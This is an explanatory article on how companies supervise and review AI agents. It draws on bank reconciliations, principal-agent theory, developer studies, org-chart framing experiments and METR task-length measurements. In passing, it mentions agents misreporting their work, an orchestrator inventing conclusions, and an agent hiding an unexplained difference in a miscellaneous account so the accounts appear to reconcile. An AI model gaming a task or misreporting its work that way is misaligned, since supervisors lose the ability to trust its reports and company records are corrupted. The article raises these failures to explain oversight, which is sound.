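# Supervising and Reviewing AI Agents at Work

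## What does it mean to supervise AI agents at work?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through tools such as email, databases or code. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. Companies now give agents work that employees used to do, from answering customers to writing software. The company is still responsible for that work, so someone has to supervise it. The agent's supervisor is the person who assigns the work, writes down how it should be done, decides what the agent may access, and checks the results, whatever their job title.

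A monthly bank reconciliation is a good example because most organizations do one and the steps are easy to follow. Badgett's *The Bank Reconciliation* describes it for local governments as a comparison of the activity on the bank statement with the transactions in the general ledger, the organization's master record of its money. The two rarely agree at first. Suppose the March statement closes at $48,200 while the ledger shows $46,150. A bookkeeper finds a $2,100 payment in the ledger that hasn't reached the bank yet, and a $50 bank fee missing from the ledger. Subtracting the payment from the bank's figure and the fee from the ledger's brings both to $46,100, so the account reconciles. Someone then has to record the fee.

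If the figures still differ after that, the cause could be a typing error, a mistake at the bank, or theft. *Best Practices for Bank Reconciliations* (Washington State Auditor's Office, 2023) therefore calls for reconciling every account at least once a month.

### One job, three kinds of software

Companies used software for this job long before language models. A matching script pairs each line of the statement with a ledger entry of the same amount and roughly the same date, then lists whatever it can't match. This is fixed automation, in which programmers write the rules in advance and the script applies them unchanged every month. If a customer pays three invoices with a single transfer and no rule covers that case, the script lists the transfer as unmatched and a person has to sort it out.

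A chatbot can help with the leftovers. The bookkeeper pastes them in, asks what might explain the odd transfer, reads the answer, asks a follow-up question, and then checks the ledger herself. The chatbot only produces text. People do a lot of useful work this way. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* describes a ten-month trial in which 45 cybersecurity analysts put more than 3,000 questions to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The analysts asked for a recommendation in only 4% of the questions. They mostly wanted help reading evidence, and made the decisions themselves.

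A supervisor gives an agent a whole job, such as "reconcile the March operating account and hand back the reconciliation, with a list of anything you can't explain". The agent downloads the statement, pulls the ledger entries and matches the two. Without being told to, it then searches the mailbox and finds the customer's note listing the three invoices. It also drafts an entry for the bank fee. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, distinguishes agentic systems by this kind of independence. According to its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), they can pursue a goal across multiple steps without step-by-step human instruction, potentially with some freedom over how to get there.

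In practice, the line between agents and fixed automation is blurry. Agents usually contain some fixed automation, and those that do reconciliations should, because language models are often weak at arithmetic, as the FRC notes, and do better when they pass the sums to a calculator or a script. Some agents also have very little freedom. One of the FRC's worked examples is a tool that reads a client's contracts and picks out the risky ones for an auditor to test. It runs through several steps unaided and can refer a hard case to a person, but people designed the whole sequence in advance. It is useful to ask how much of a product's sequence of steps its designers fixed, since that determines how much a supervisor can predict.

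The distinction matters to a supervisor mostly because a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent may already have acted. Alexander Feick is a vice president at eSentire, the security company that ran the GPT-4 trial with Australia's national science agency. He told ITPro that the failure to worry about with agents is that a system has changed a record or contacted a customer, and the company using it is now accountable for the outcome.

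### The orchestrator

Suppose the company has twelve bank accounts. One agent could work through them in turn, or a lead agent could give each account to a separate agent and assemble the results. The lead agent is then the orchestrator, which is the agent or model that splits a job into parts, hands them to other agents and combines what they return. The orchestrator and the other agents need not be separate products. The FRC observes that a single language model often plays several roles in one system, including orchestrator, in response to different prompts.

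The FRC says an orchestrator may interpret the goal, design a program of work to reach it, integrate the outputs of the other components, and manage feedback and repeat attempts. An error in any of these spreads because the rest of the system works from the orchestrator's output. If the orchestrator drops one of the twelve accounts while interpreting the goal, the other agents can reconcile the remaining eleven correctly and still leave one unchecked. When it combines results, it may invent a conclusion and attribute it to another agent. On long jobs, the meaning of the original instruction also drifts a little each time the system compresses it to save space.

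Designers can take some of these responsibilities away from the orchestrator. When a task is the same or nearly the same every time, such as a reconciliation, they can write the program of work themselves and leave the orchestrator to carry it out. According to the FRC, more autonomy often makes the system more flexible but may also make it riskier.

### What "human in the loop" means for an agent

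The FRC defines a human in the loop as a person who directs, authorizes or reviews a system's actions or outputs while it is running. A chatbot needs no special arrangement for this, because a person prompts each step and can read each answer. With an agent, the person may set the goal at the start (unless the designers have already fixed it), supply information, and then check the agent's work at control points. A control point is a defined moment when the agent must stop so a person can check its work or decide what happens next.

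Somebody has to choose those moments. The FRC says a check can be triggered when an intermediate result is ready, when the agent is about to take a certain kind of action, or after a set amount of time or activity. For the reconciliation, a supervisor might require the agent to stop before it posts anything to the ledger and whenever an unexplained difference exceeds $500. Nobody watches the agent between those stops. The FRC calls checking during the work "oversight" and checking the final output "review."

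"Human in the loop" can describe very different amounts of work, as two of the FRC's worked examples for a hypothetical audit firm show. In one, a tool that is not an agent summarizes a client's board minutes, and the auditor must also read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. In the other, which uses the contract tool, the auditor considers whether the output as a whole fits what they know of the client and answers questions when the tool refers a doubtful case, but nobody goes through the tool's verdicts contract by contract.

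The contract design also relies on the model to flag its own uncertainty, and the FRC warns that some tools sound confident when they are wrong. To address this, its hypothetical firm gives the tool deliberately ambiguous contracts before release to see whether it refers them. The test is sensible, but it can't cover ambiguities that nobody thought of. So a company's claim that its agent has a human in the loop means little unless the company also says when that person looks and what they look at.

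### Four tasks, and the accounting words for them

Supervising an agent means assigning work, writing procedures, limiting access and reviewing output. Managers already do all four for human staff, and accounting has unusually explicit rules for these tasks.

A supervisor assigns work by telling staff what the job is for, what to do and when, and what might complicate it. *AS 1201* describes this in roughly the same words. It is the supervision standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Managers write procedures to record standing arrangements. In one small organization's staff manual, *Bank reconciliation*, the accounting assistant reconciles each account before the 20th of the month, and the senior accountant reviews the result, including a sample of the supporting documents. Managers limit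 access by keeping certain powers away from certain people. For example, the Louisiana Legislative Auditor says the reviewer of a reconciliation should not handle cash, post to the ledgers or prepare checks. Supervisors review output by asking whether the person did the work and documented it, whether it achieved its purpose, and whether the results support the conclusion. The PCAOB sets these questions for audit teams.

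How much supervision a worker needs is a matter of judgment. The PCAOB tells supervisors to weigh the nature of the work, the risk of a serious error in the accounts, and the worker's knowledge, skill and ability. A new hire on a complicated account gets more attention than an experienced colleague on a simple one.

In accounting, the preparer does a piece of work, and the reviewer checks it before anyone relies on it. In the manual above, the assistant is the preparer and the senior accountant is the reviewer. A workpaper records what the preparer did, the evidence used, and the conclusion reached, so that another person can check the work. *AS 1215*, the PCAOB's documentation standard, requires workpapers to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand what the team did and concluded, and to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

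Sign-off means that a named person accepts a piece of work on record and takes responsibility for it. The record can be very simple. The University System of Georgia's *1.9 Reconciliations* lists four items to keep on file, which are the preparer, the date prepared, the reviewer, and the date reviewed.

A control is a step built into a process to prevent or detect errors or misuse. The reviewer's check is a control on the reconciliation, and the reconciliation is itself a control. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Bank Reconciliations* calls it necessary to protect cash against fraud and losses. A company that gives its reconciliations to an agent has therefore handed over one of the checks on its own books. A reconciliation that looks finished but is wrong can be worse than a missing one, because people stop looking for errors.

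Accounting is also a useful comparison because its firms have long sold work that juniors do and seniors check, with the seniors answering for the result. In an audit, the engagement partner is responsible. Under the PCAOB's rules, the partner may ask other team members to help supervise and review, but their help does not reduce the partner's own responsibility. Companies that use agents need a similar arrangement because they too want one person to answer for more work than that person could do alone. Many don't have one yet. ITPro reports that in a 2025 survey of 2,025 office workers in the United States and Britain by the software company Asana, a third had no idea whom to contact when a problem with AI came up.

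The comparison has an obvious weakness because accountants designed these controls for people, and an agent is not a junior employee. Each control needs its own argument about whether it still works when an agent prepares the work.

### How many companies use agents

The best recent figures come from a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted between May 4 and June 8, 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). The survey defined agents much as above, as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents at organizations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% said their organization was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%.

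These figures are percentages of survey respondents. A Financial Times column in The Irish Times reported the first figure as 40% of large companies using agents widely. That is a stronger claim than the survey supports, because one function was enough to count and respondents judged for themselves what "scaling" meant. Agents were most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, so the bank reconciliation example, though convenient, is probably not typical.

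Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organization's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same as the year before, even though 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. The earnings question covered all kinds of AI, so the result can't show whether agents in particular increase earnings. It suggests that wider use of AI has not, so far, led more organizations to see earnings gains from it.

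Figures on how many people will manage agents are mostly forecasts. In Microsoft's *The 2025 Annual Work Trend Index* (2025), 36% of business leaders expected their teams to be managing agents within five years, and 41% expected them to be training agents. These predictions date from spring 2025, and Microsoft sells agents. There is some reason to discount such predictions. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organization's workforce over the following year, but a year later 14% reported that it had.

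According to Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), the number of active agents in its Microsoft 365 products grew fifteenfold in the year to March 2026, and eighteenfold in large enterprises. An agent counts as active if a person used it on even one day in a 28-day period, or if it completed even one run by itself. The count shows that companies are switching on many more agents, but it doesn't measure how much work those agents finish or how much of that work anybody checks.

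## How does supervising an agent differ from managing an employee?

When a finance manager gives the March reconciliation to a new bookkeeper, the manager can see the finished reconciliation but not how carefully the bookkeeper did it. She may have traced every unmatched item to a document, or she may have approved the last ten without checking them so she could leave early. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, and much of ordinary management, from bonuses to spot checks, exists to deal with it. AI agents fit this problem badly, which explains much of what a supervisor has to do differently.

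### Hidden effort and unclear goals

In his Nobel lecture, the economist Bengt Holmstrom (2018) traces the early models of the principal-agent problem to a few papers from 1969 to 1975. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract in which one person, the principal, engages another, the agent, to act on the principal's behalf, with some authority to make decisions. (The agent here is a person, since the term long predates AI agents.) If both look after their own interests, the agent won't always do what is best for the principal. The principal can offer incentives or pay for monitoring, and the agent can pay for some kind of guarantee, but some loss usually remains.

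Holmstrom worked out what this means for pay in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). In his model, an employee chooses how much effort, a, to make, and the result, x, depends on that effort and on luck. The employer sees x but not a. The employee's satisfaction is U(w) − V(a), where w is pay and V(a) is how much they dislike the effort, which rises as they work harder. The employer must therefore choose a pay rule, s(x), that depends only on the result, knowing that the employee will choose whatever effort suits them best.

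His example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. With one set of numbers, an owner who could see the effort would pay a flat 1/4 and get an effort of 1 (the units are arbitrary). With a flat wage and nobody watching, the repairman would do nothing. If the owner sees only how long the machine ran, x, the best rule is to pay s(x) = (x/2 + 1/4)², which is 1/16 if the machine breaks down at once and more the longer it runs. The repairman then chooses an effort of 1/2, half what the owner would get if he could see the effort, and his pay depends partly on luck, which he dislikes.

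An AI agent has no wage, career or reputation to protect, and effort isn't a burden to it that pay could make up for. Holmstrom covers something close to this case in a footnote. If effort is no burden up to some limit and impossible beyond it, the worker works to the limit and the hidden-effort problem disappears. For an AI agent, the model, the tools and the computing budget set the limit. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multi-Task Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe two functions of pay, allocating risk and rewarding productive work. Pay serves neither function for an AI agent. Agents sometimes misreport what they did, but a bonus wouldn't change that.

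The repairman model also depends on everyone knowing what x is. Unlike money, most jobs need explaining. Suppose a supervisor tells an agent to make the March account reconcile. The agent could do this by posting the unexplained difference to a miscellaneous account, which would hide what the reconciliation was supposed to find. A bookkeeper could do the same, but she knows what reconciliations are for and what might happen to her if someone noticed. Whether an agent avoids the shortcut depends on its training, its access and its brief (the instruction for this piece of work). A manager worries about an employee's effort as well as understanding, whereas an agent's supervisor worries mostly that the goal was incomplete or that the agent will pursue it too literally.

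Monitoring carries over to AI agents better than incentives do. Jensen and Meckling use the word broadly, to include budget restrictions and operating rules as well as watching what someone does, and companies can use all of these on agents. Watching is easier in one respect, because software can record every command an agent runs, whereas nobody records every time a bookkeeper looks at an invoice. Holmstrom proved that any extra information about an employee's actions, however imperfect, can make both sides better off, because the employer can tie pay to it. A company can't use an agent's log this way, so the log helps only if somebody reads it and changes something.

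### How developers supervise coding agents

Software developers were among the first to delegate whole tasks to agents, so their habits are a reasonable guide to what supervision involves in practice. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (September 2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues observed 19 developers with between 3 and 26 years of experience. Each developer brought a task from their own project, such as fixing order bugs in trading software or adding sound effects to a game. They worked on it with their usual agent for about 40 minutes, sharing their screens and thinking aloud. Afterwards, each drew a diagram of how they supervise.

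Park and colleagues compared the diagrams with an older account by Sheridan, who studied how people supervise aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. In that account, a supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine by turning the plan into commands, monitors it, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the experience. The developers' work had seven stages instead: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix, and update assets.

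Because a developer can write the plan in ordinary English and hand it straight to the agent, planning and the first round of teaching become one activity. Teaching now means the follow-up instructions a developer gives after finding something wrong, and a manual fix means the developer gives up on explaining and corrects it personally. Waiting became a stage because the agent works independently and developers often stop watching it. Some plan the next job in the meantime, and one reported watching YouTube. They need a separate review at the end because they didn't see how the work was done.

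The last change is the most relevant to anyone used to managing people. In Sheridan's account, the supervisor remembers what they learn, whereas Park's developers write it in a file for the agent to read next time.

Park and colleagues then used the seven stages to analyze 102 Reddit discussions, with 12,912 comments, from the summer of 2026. Developers struggled to keep agents to what they had intended, to get code that was good as well as working, and to keep understanding a program they hadn't written. They coped by putting more effort into planning, having other agents do some of the supervising, and turning advice they kept repeating into reusable files and automatic checks. The researchers read 30 of the discussions closely and marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 were about review and 73 about monitoring. These counts don't measure how developers spend their time,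 since people may write more about whatever annoys them.

The study describes what developers do but doesn't measure whether it works. Several developers on Reddit were convinced that a better plan saved them corrections later, and Park and colleagues leave testing this to future research. The sessions were also short, and participants saw Sheridan's five stages before drawing their own, which may have influenced the stages they chose.

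### What a new hire has that an agent lacks

Employees learn a lot that nobody writes down. By her third month, a bookkeeper knows which customer always pays late and that the controller wants to hear about any payment to the owner's relatives. An agent has its general training and whatever information it gets from its supervisor and the company's files. One of Park's participants said that a plan can't capture everything they want and that the agent fills some of the gaps by guessing, so in review they compare the result with what they intended. Another said that most of their corrections were for things they had failed to communicate.

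A bookkeeper remembers corrections. If her manager explains in March where bank fees go, she shouldn't need telling again in April. Correcting an agent normally doesn't change the underlying language model, so the correction lasts only as long as the conversation, or as long as it stays in a file that the agent reads before the next job. One developer on Reddit has the agent log each of its own mistakes in such a file. Maintaining these files is extra work for the supervisor, but the company can give the same file to fifty agents and still has it when staff leave.

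Agents often respond well to correction within a single job. One participant said that an agent usually fixes a bug when told about it. But a long series of corrections can make things worse. A developer on Reddit complained of "scope drift over long sessions," in which the agent starts building on its own earlier assumptions.

Because an agent works faster than an employee, a misunderstanding can do more damage before anyone notices it. A bookkeeper who has the wrong idea at ten o'clock has perhaps miscoded a few dozen entries by lunch, and she may well have mentioned something odd to a colleague by then. An agent could miscode a whole year's entries in the same time. Some developers therefore run a small test automatically after every edit, so that the agent can detect an error before making further edits that depend on it. Others run several agents at once, which raises the separate problem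 of how many one person can supervise.

Managers also extrapolate from one task to another, presuming that an employee who can reconcile the payroll account can reconcile petty cash. This is less safe with an agent, because a language model that explains a discrepancy well may still get the subtraction wrong. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, observe that the same system may perform like an expert on a large dataset and like an intern in an unfamiliar situation. They are consultants describing what they have seen, and they do not measure how uneven agents are. Testing an agent on each kind of task before relying on it for that kind is still a sensible precaution, since it takes little effort.

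Agents also differ from employees in when they ask questions. A new hire may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. An agent has no such fear, but it will often guess where a sensible person would ask. Developers have partly remedied this with planning tools that make the agent interview them about the task before it starts.

Companies can rely less on agents than on employees to object to improper instructions. A bookkeeper who thinks an entry is improper can refuse to post it, and if her manager insists, she can go over his head. An agent may refuse too, if its developers trained it to, but it's risky to count on that when the person giving the improper instruction also configures the agent. So a company that replaces the bookkeeper with an agent may lose a check on the manager.

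### What stays the same

Much of managing an employee carries over to supervising an agent. In every plan, one of Park's participants states the situation, what would count as success, and what to watch out for. This is close to what the PCAOB tells audit supervisors to explain to their staff. Feedback still matters, even if it has to go into a file. Like junior staff, agents need to be told when to stop and refer a problem to a supervisor.

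*Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends treating agents less like new technology and more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation. This is a sensible checklist for managers. BNY's chief information officer says the bank does something similar, onboarding what it calls digital employees and monitoring them continuously, while its people remain accountable. But managers can adopt these practices without calling agents employees, and the term may have effects of its own.

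### Five ways to think about an agent

According to Ferrazzi and Smith, people tend to approach an agent through one of five mental models.

| Model | What the person does | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Gives a narrow command and checks the output | Summarizing a meeting | The approach falls short as the agent gains autonomy |
| Intern | Supplies context, inspects closely, gradually widens the job | Drafting a client briefing | The person micromanages work the agent already does reliably |
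| Service provider | Sets the outcome, the limits and the points for escalation, and leaves the method open | Running a purchasing process | The person loses sight of the work |
| Teammate | Works with the agent continuously on a shared problem | Coordinating a product launch | The person assumes it knows the context or shares responsibility |
| Expert | Asks for analysis beyond their own abilities | Finding operational risks in a complex dataset | The person stops questioning it |

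Ferrazzi and Smith don't say how common each model is or whether people who choose well get better results, and their firm coaches executives on working with AI. Still, the scheme is useful if it leads a supervisor to think about tasks instead of products. They recommend choosing the model by the task, the risk and the agent's record. A supervisor might treat a reconciliation agent as an intern for the first few months, checking every match, and later as a service provider that reports only exceptions. If the company changes banks, the supervisor should probably treat the agent as an intern again.

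Most of the risks in the table rest on the assumption that how people think of an agent affects how closely they check it. Researchers can test this assumption.

### Does calling an agent an employee change the checking?

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources for *Putting AI on the Org Chart* and found that 23% worked for organizations that list AI agents on an organizational or workflow chart. They then ran an experiment, dated January 2026 in the trial's registration (*AI Framing and Review Behavior*), in which managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. The researchers told some participants that the managers themselves had produced the drafts with an AI tool, others that the drafts came from an AI employee called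 ALEX-3, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had written them. The documents were the same regardless of the stated source.

Among the 813 managers in the final analysis, calling the AI an employee made no detectable difference on average to any of the main outcomes. An effect appeared only among those whose organizations already had agents on a chart. Their accuracy score, which combines the share of errors they caught with the share of their flags that were correct, was about 7 points lower for ALEX-3 than for the AI tool, a 16% drop from 44 out of 100. They were also more likely to ask for another reviewer when an unnecessary request would cost them money, by 22 percentage points on a base of 50%. The human Alex had no comparable effect.

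Wiles gave a possible explanation in PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone*. When you find a mistake in a spreadsheet, you think you made it. But if you started calling the spreadsheet Steve, she said, "at some point you might be convinced that Steve made a mistake."

Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, but they couldn't assign managers to companies. The subgroup was also small, with only about 60 managers seeing each label if the survey's 23% held in the final sample. They checked whether company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI produced the same pattern, and none did. The paper is still a preliminary draft. These managers caught less with ALEX-3 than with the tool, but their decisions about asking for help matched their actual performance better. To some extent they acted as if they knew they were catching less, so their extra requests for review weren't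 purely attempts to shift responsibility.

Summaries of the study tend to omit the subgroup in which the effect appeared. Boston Consulting Group's summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports 18% fewer errors found, as though the result applied to managers in general, and Ferrazzi and Smith do the same. Krass, however, reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart* that the differences across the whole sample were insignificant. On this evidence, a company that has never put an agent on its org chart has little reason to worry about the word "employee," but one that has should probably check whether its reviewers have become less careful.

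### Who answers for an agent's mistakes?

A company can warn or dismiss a bookkeeper, or sue her in a serious case, but it can't do any of this to an agent. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that nobody was going to "give it a low performance review or not pay it a bonus." Legal commentary in the National Law Review advises employers that responsibility falls on the employee who deployed the agent for the task, even if the agent has a human name and sits above that employee on the organization chart. This advice about workplace policy is harder to apply when a vendor built the agent, the IT department installed it and a manager inherited it from her predecessor, because it isn't obvious who deployed it.

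Agents arguably concentrate blame on the supervisor. When a bookkeeper prepares a reconciliation and a manager reviews it, both can answer for an error. If an agent prepares it instead, only the manager can. ITPro reports that AI is concentrating accountability in fewer employees, though its sources are mostly people who sell AI or related services.

Better evidence comes from Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. In four experiments with about 1,800 participants in total, people read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. On a 0-to-100 scale, participants assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was another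 human, even when they had to imagine being that human themselves. This seems to be because people see an AI as less free to act otherwise. These were imagined cases, the researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance, and the human was the AI's partner rather than its supervisor.

If blame depends on perceived freedom, it could move back toward the machine as agents become more independent. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) offers some support. On one of its measures, participants scored the human at 88.7 and the agentic tool at 56.7 when the AI had low agency. When it had medium agency, they scored the human at 25.0 and the tool at 78.4. Two other measures showed the same reversal, but a fourth didn't.

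The experiment with ALEX-3 allows a more direct comparison because its managers were reviewing work they had to approve. Managers who believed an AI tool had drafted the documents assigned themselves 59% of the responsibility for them. Those who believed a human employee had drafted them assigned themselves about 3 points less, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In organizations with agents on their org charts, labeling the AI an employee moved about 9 points of responsibility away from the manager and about 8 points toward the AI, although the statistical evidence for this shift is weaker than for the drop in accuracy. Krass describes a company where, when an agent called Kevin gets something wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

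That looks more like diffusion of responsibility, and there are other signs of it. PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight* relays a Harvard Business Review argument that responsibility for an agent's bad decision is often spread among the developer, the business unit, IT and risk management. Besides the third of office workers who didn't know whom to contact about an AI problem, ITPro cites a 2025 Wharton report in which a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI.

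Both claims could be true at different times. While an agent is working normally, nobody in particular may feel responsible for it, and once it causes harm, people may look for the nearest human to blame. Supervisors would then be blamed without having had clear authority beforehand. This is a guess, because none of these studies followed a real agent's mistake through a company to see who was held responsible.

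Wiles and colleagues recommend giving each agent a named human owner and setting minimum standards for review. The owner also needs the power to change the agent's instructions, cut its access or switch it off, because otherwise they could be held responsible for mistakes they had no way to prevent.

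## Which work should go to an agent, and how is it assigned?

The owner of an agent has to decide which work to give it. A successful trial doesn't settle this, because an agent that succeeds seven times out of ten can be useful on one task and harmful on another. Five properties of the task explain most of the difference: how easily someone can check the result, whether anyone can undo a mistake, how much harm a mistake does, how long the task is, and how much it depends on things nobody wrote down.

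### Five properties of a task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how people and agents should hand work to one another, lists eleven task characteristics, including versions of all five.

Quick checking limits the harm from a failure, because a supervisor who sees within a minute that the work is wrong has lost little and can try again. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs and program code, which software can often check, with open-ended research, which requires either a highly trusted worker or expensive oversight. Agents also seem to do better on checkable work. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, agents can often complete very large software jobs if the result is easy and cheap to verify. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new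 evaluations, a task whose results are hard to check. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A quick check can fail to show whether the agent did the task properly, though. A reviewer can see in seconds that the two totals on a reconciliation agree, but what matters is how much work it takes to check that the agent explained each difference correctly instead of hiding it.

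Whether anyone can undo a mistake often depends on where the task ends. A supervisor can discard a bad email if the agent has only drafted it, but she can't unsend it. A company can therefore make many tasks safer by having the agent prepare the action and a person carry it out.

How serious an error is and whether it can be reversed are separate questions. An invitation sent with the wrong room number does very little harm, even though nobody can recall it. Correcting a wrong discount on 10,000 invoices is possible but could take weeks.

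Unwritten context, such as which customer always pays late, is harder to see because the people who have it rarely notice they are using it. A supervisor can write it down or let the agent search old emails for it, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that tasks needing a lot of context expose more private information.

Few jobs do well on all five properties, so it often helps to split a job up. In the March reconciliation, matching statement lines to ledger entries is easy to check and changes nothing, so the agent can do it. The agent can also draft the bank fee entry for a person to post. If a deposit is missing and the explanation may involve the owner's brother, the controller should probably handle it herself.

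### How long a task can an agent handle?

Length matters because a longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. For example, if an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the job, it will finish a 20-step job 82% of the time and a 100-step job only 37% of the time. These figures are rough, because real agents catch some of their own mistakes.

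METR measures the effect with a "time horizon". A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that an agent using the model will succeed half the time. Length here is the time a human expert needs, so it reflects the task's difficulty rather than the agent's running time. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers pay experienced professionals to do most of the tasks, run the agent six times on each one, and fit a curve that predicts success from the human time.

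In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to its chart with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR can't be more exact because its tasks don't measure reliably above that length. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. So if a supervisor gives this model tasks like METR's that each amount to two days' work, she should expect to reject roughly half of them. To get four successes in five, she would have to keep the tasks to about a morning's work.

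Even an 80% success rate is too low for many purposes. A company wouldn't keep a bookkeeper who got one reconciliation in five wrong. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Marcus objects that a chart based on only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

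These figures go out of date quickly. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Less than three weeks later, Mythos almost reached 3.4 hours. In November, METR published a further update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

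A supervisor can't simply look up her task on METR's curve. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designs them to be self-contained, with success criteria that software can check. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences from real work, including that there are no other agents to deal with and that mistakes are penalized in very few of the tasks. A time horizon therefore measures little besides task length, because METR has largely removed the difficulty of checking, the consequences of errors and the unwritten context. METR also compares a two-hour task with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not an experienced employee who already knows the project.

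The horizon is also an average over tasks that differ a lot. METR cites an agent using GPT-5, an older OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A few trials on one kind of work may show which group it belongs to, which helps when choosing tasks for an agent.

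METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task. By the same reasoning, reconciling twelve bank accounts is twelve short tasks, which a supervisor can assign and check separately. A long task in METR's sense is more like tracing a discrepancy through several systems, where each discovery changes where to look next.

### How often do agents need help on real work?

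*Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives figures from OpenAI's own research staff, who use agents all day. OpenAI estimated how long each delegated task would have taken a person and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent succeeded. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range involved at least one human intervention. A supervisor who delegates a half-day task and plans to come back when it's finished will often find that the agent needed her help in the meantime.

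OpenAI's November report, also titled *Research acceleration*, estimates that between March and October 2026, the rate at which agents succeeded on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the increase may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, a caveat in the report that Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) repeats.

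The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model), but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Work that looked complete could also contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

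In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary on these reports, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. METR's corresponding figure is 3 hours (Naam puts it at 4), but it isn't measured on the same scale. METR times people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the work may be as much as ten times faster. Even so, he finds a more than tenfold gap between estimates based on METR's chart and the company data. A supervisor planning ordinary office work should probably expect results closer to the company data than to METR's chart, at least until she has tried the agent on her own tasks.

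### When does delegation save time?

A low success rate doesn't necessarily make delegation a bad idea. Take a task that needs 120 minutes by hand (all the numbers in this example are invented). Briefing the agent takes 10 minutes and reviewing its work takes 20. The supervisor rejects 30% of the attempts and redoes those by hand. On average, delegation costs

10 + 20 + 0.30 × 120 = 66 minutes,

which saves 54 minutes each time.

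Let B be the briefing time, R the review time, H the time by hand, and a the share of attempts the supervisor accepts. Delegation then costs B + R + (1 − a)H, and this is less than H whenever

a > (B + R) / H.

With these numbers, the break-even acceptance rate is 30/120, or 25%. The agent would still save a little time if the supervisor threw away two-thirds of its work.

The result depends heavily on review time. If checking takes 60 minutes instead of 20, the break-even rate rises from 25% to about 58% (70/120), and the saving at 70% acceptance falls from 54 minutes to 14. The 35% that OpenAI reports for its longer tasks would be well above the first break-even rate but below the second.

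These calculations leave out the time spent on errors that the supervisor misses. If 2% of all attempts contain a serious error that the supervisor accepts, and each one later takes 40 hours to sort out, the average time per attempt rises by 0.02 × 2,400 minutes, or 48 minutes.

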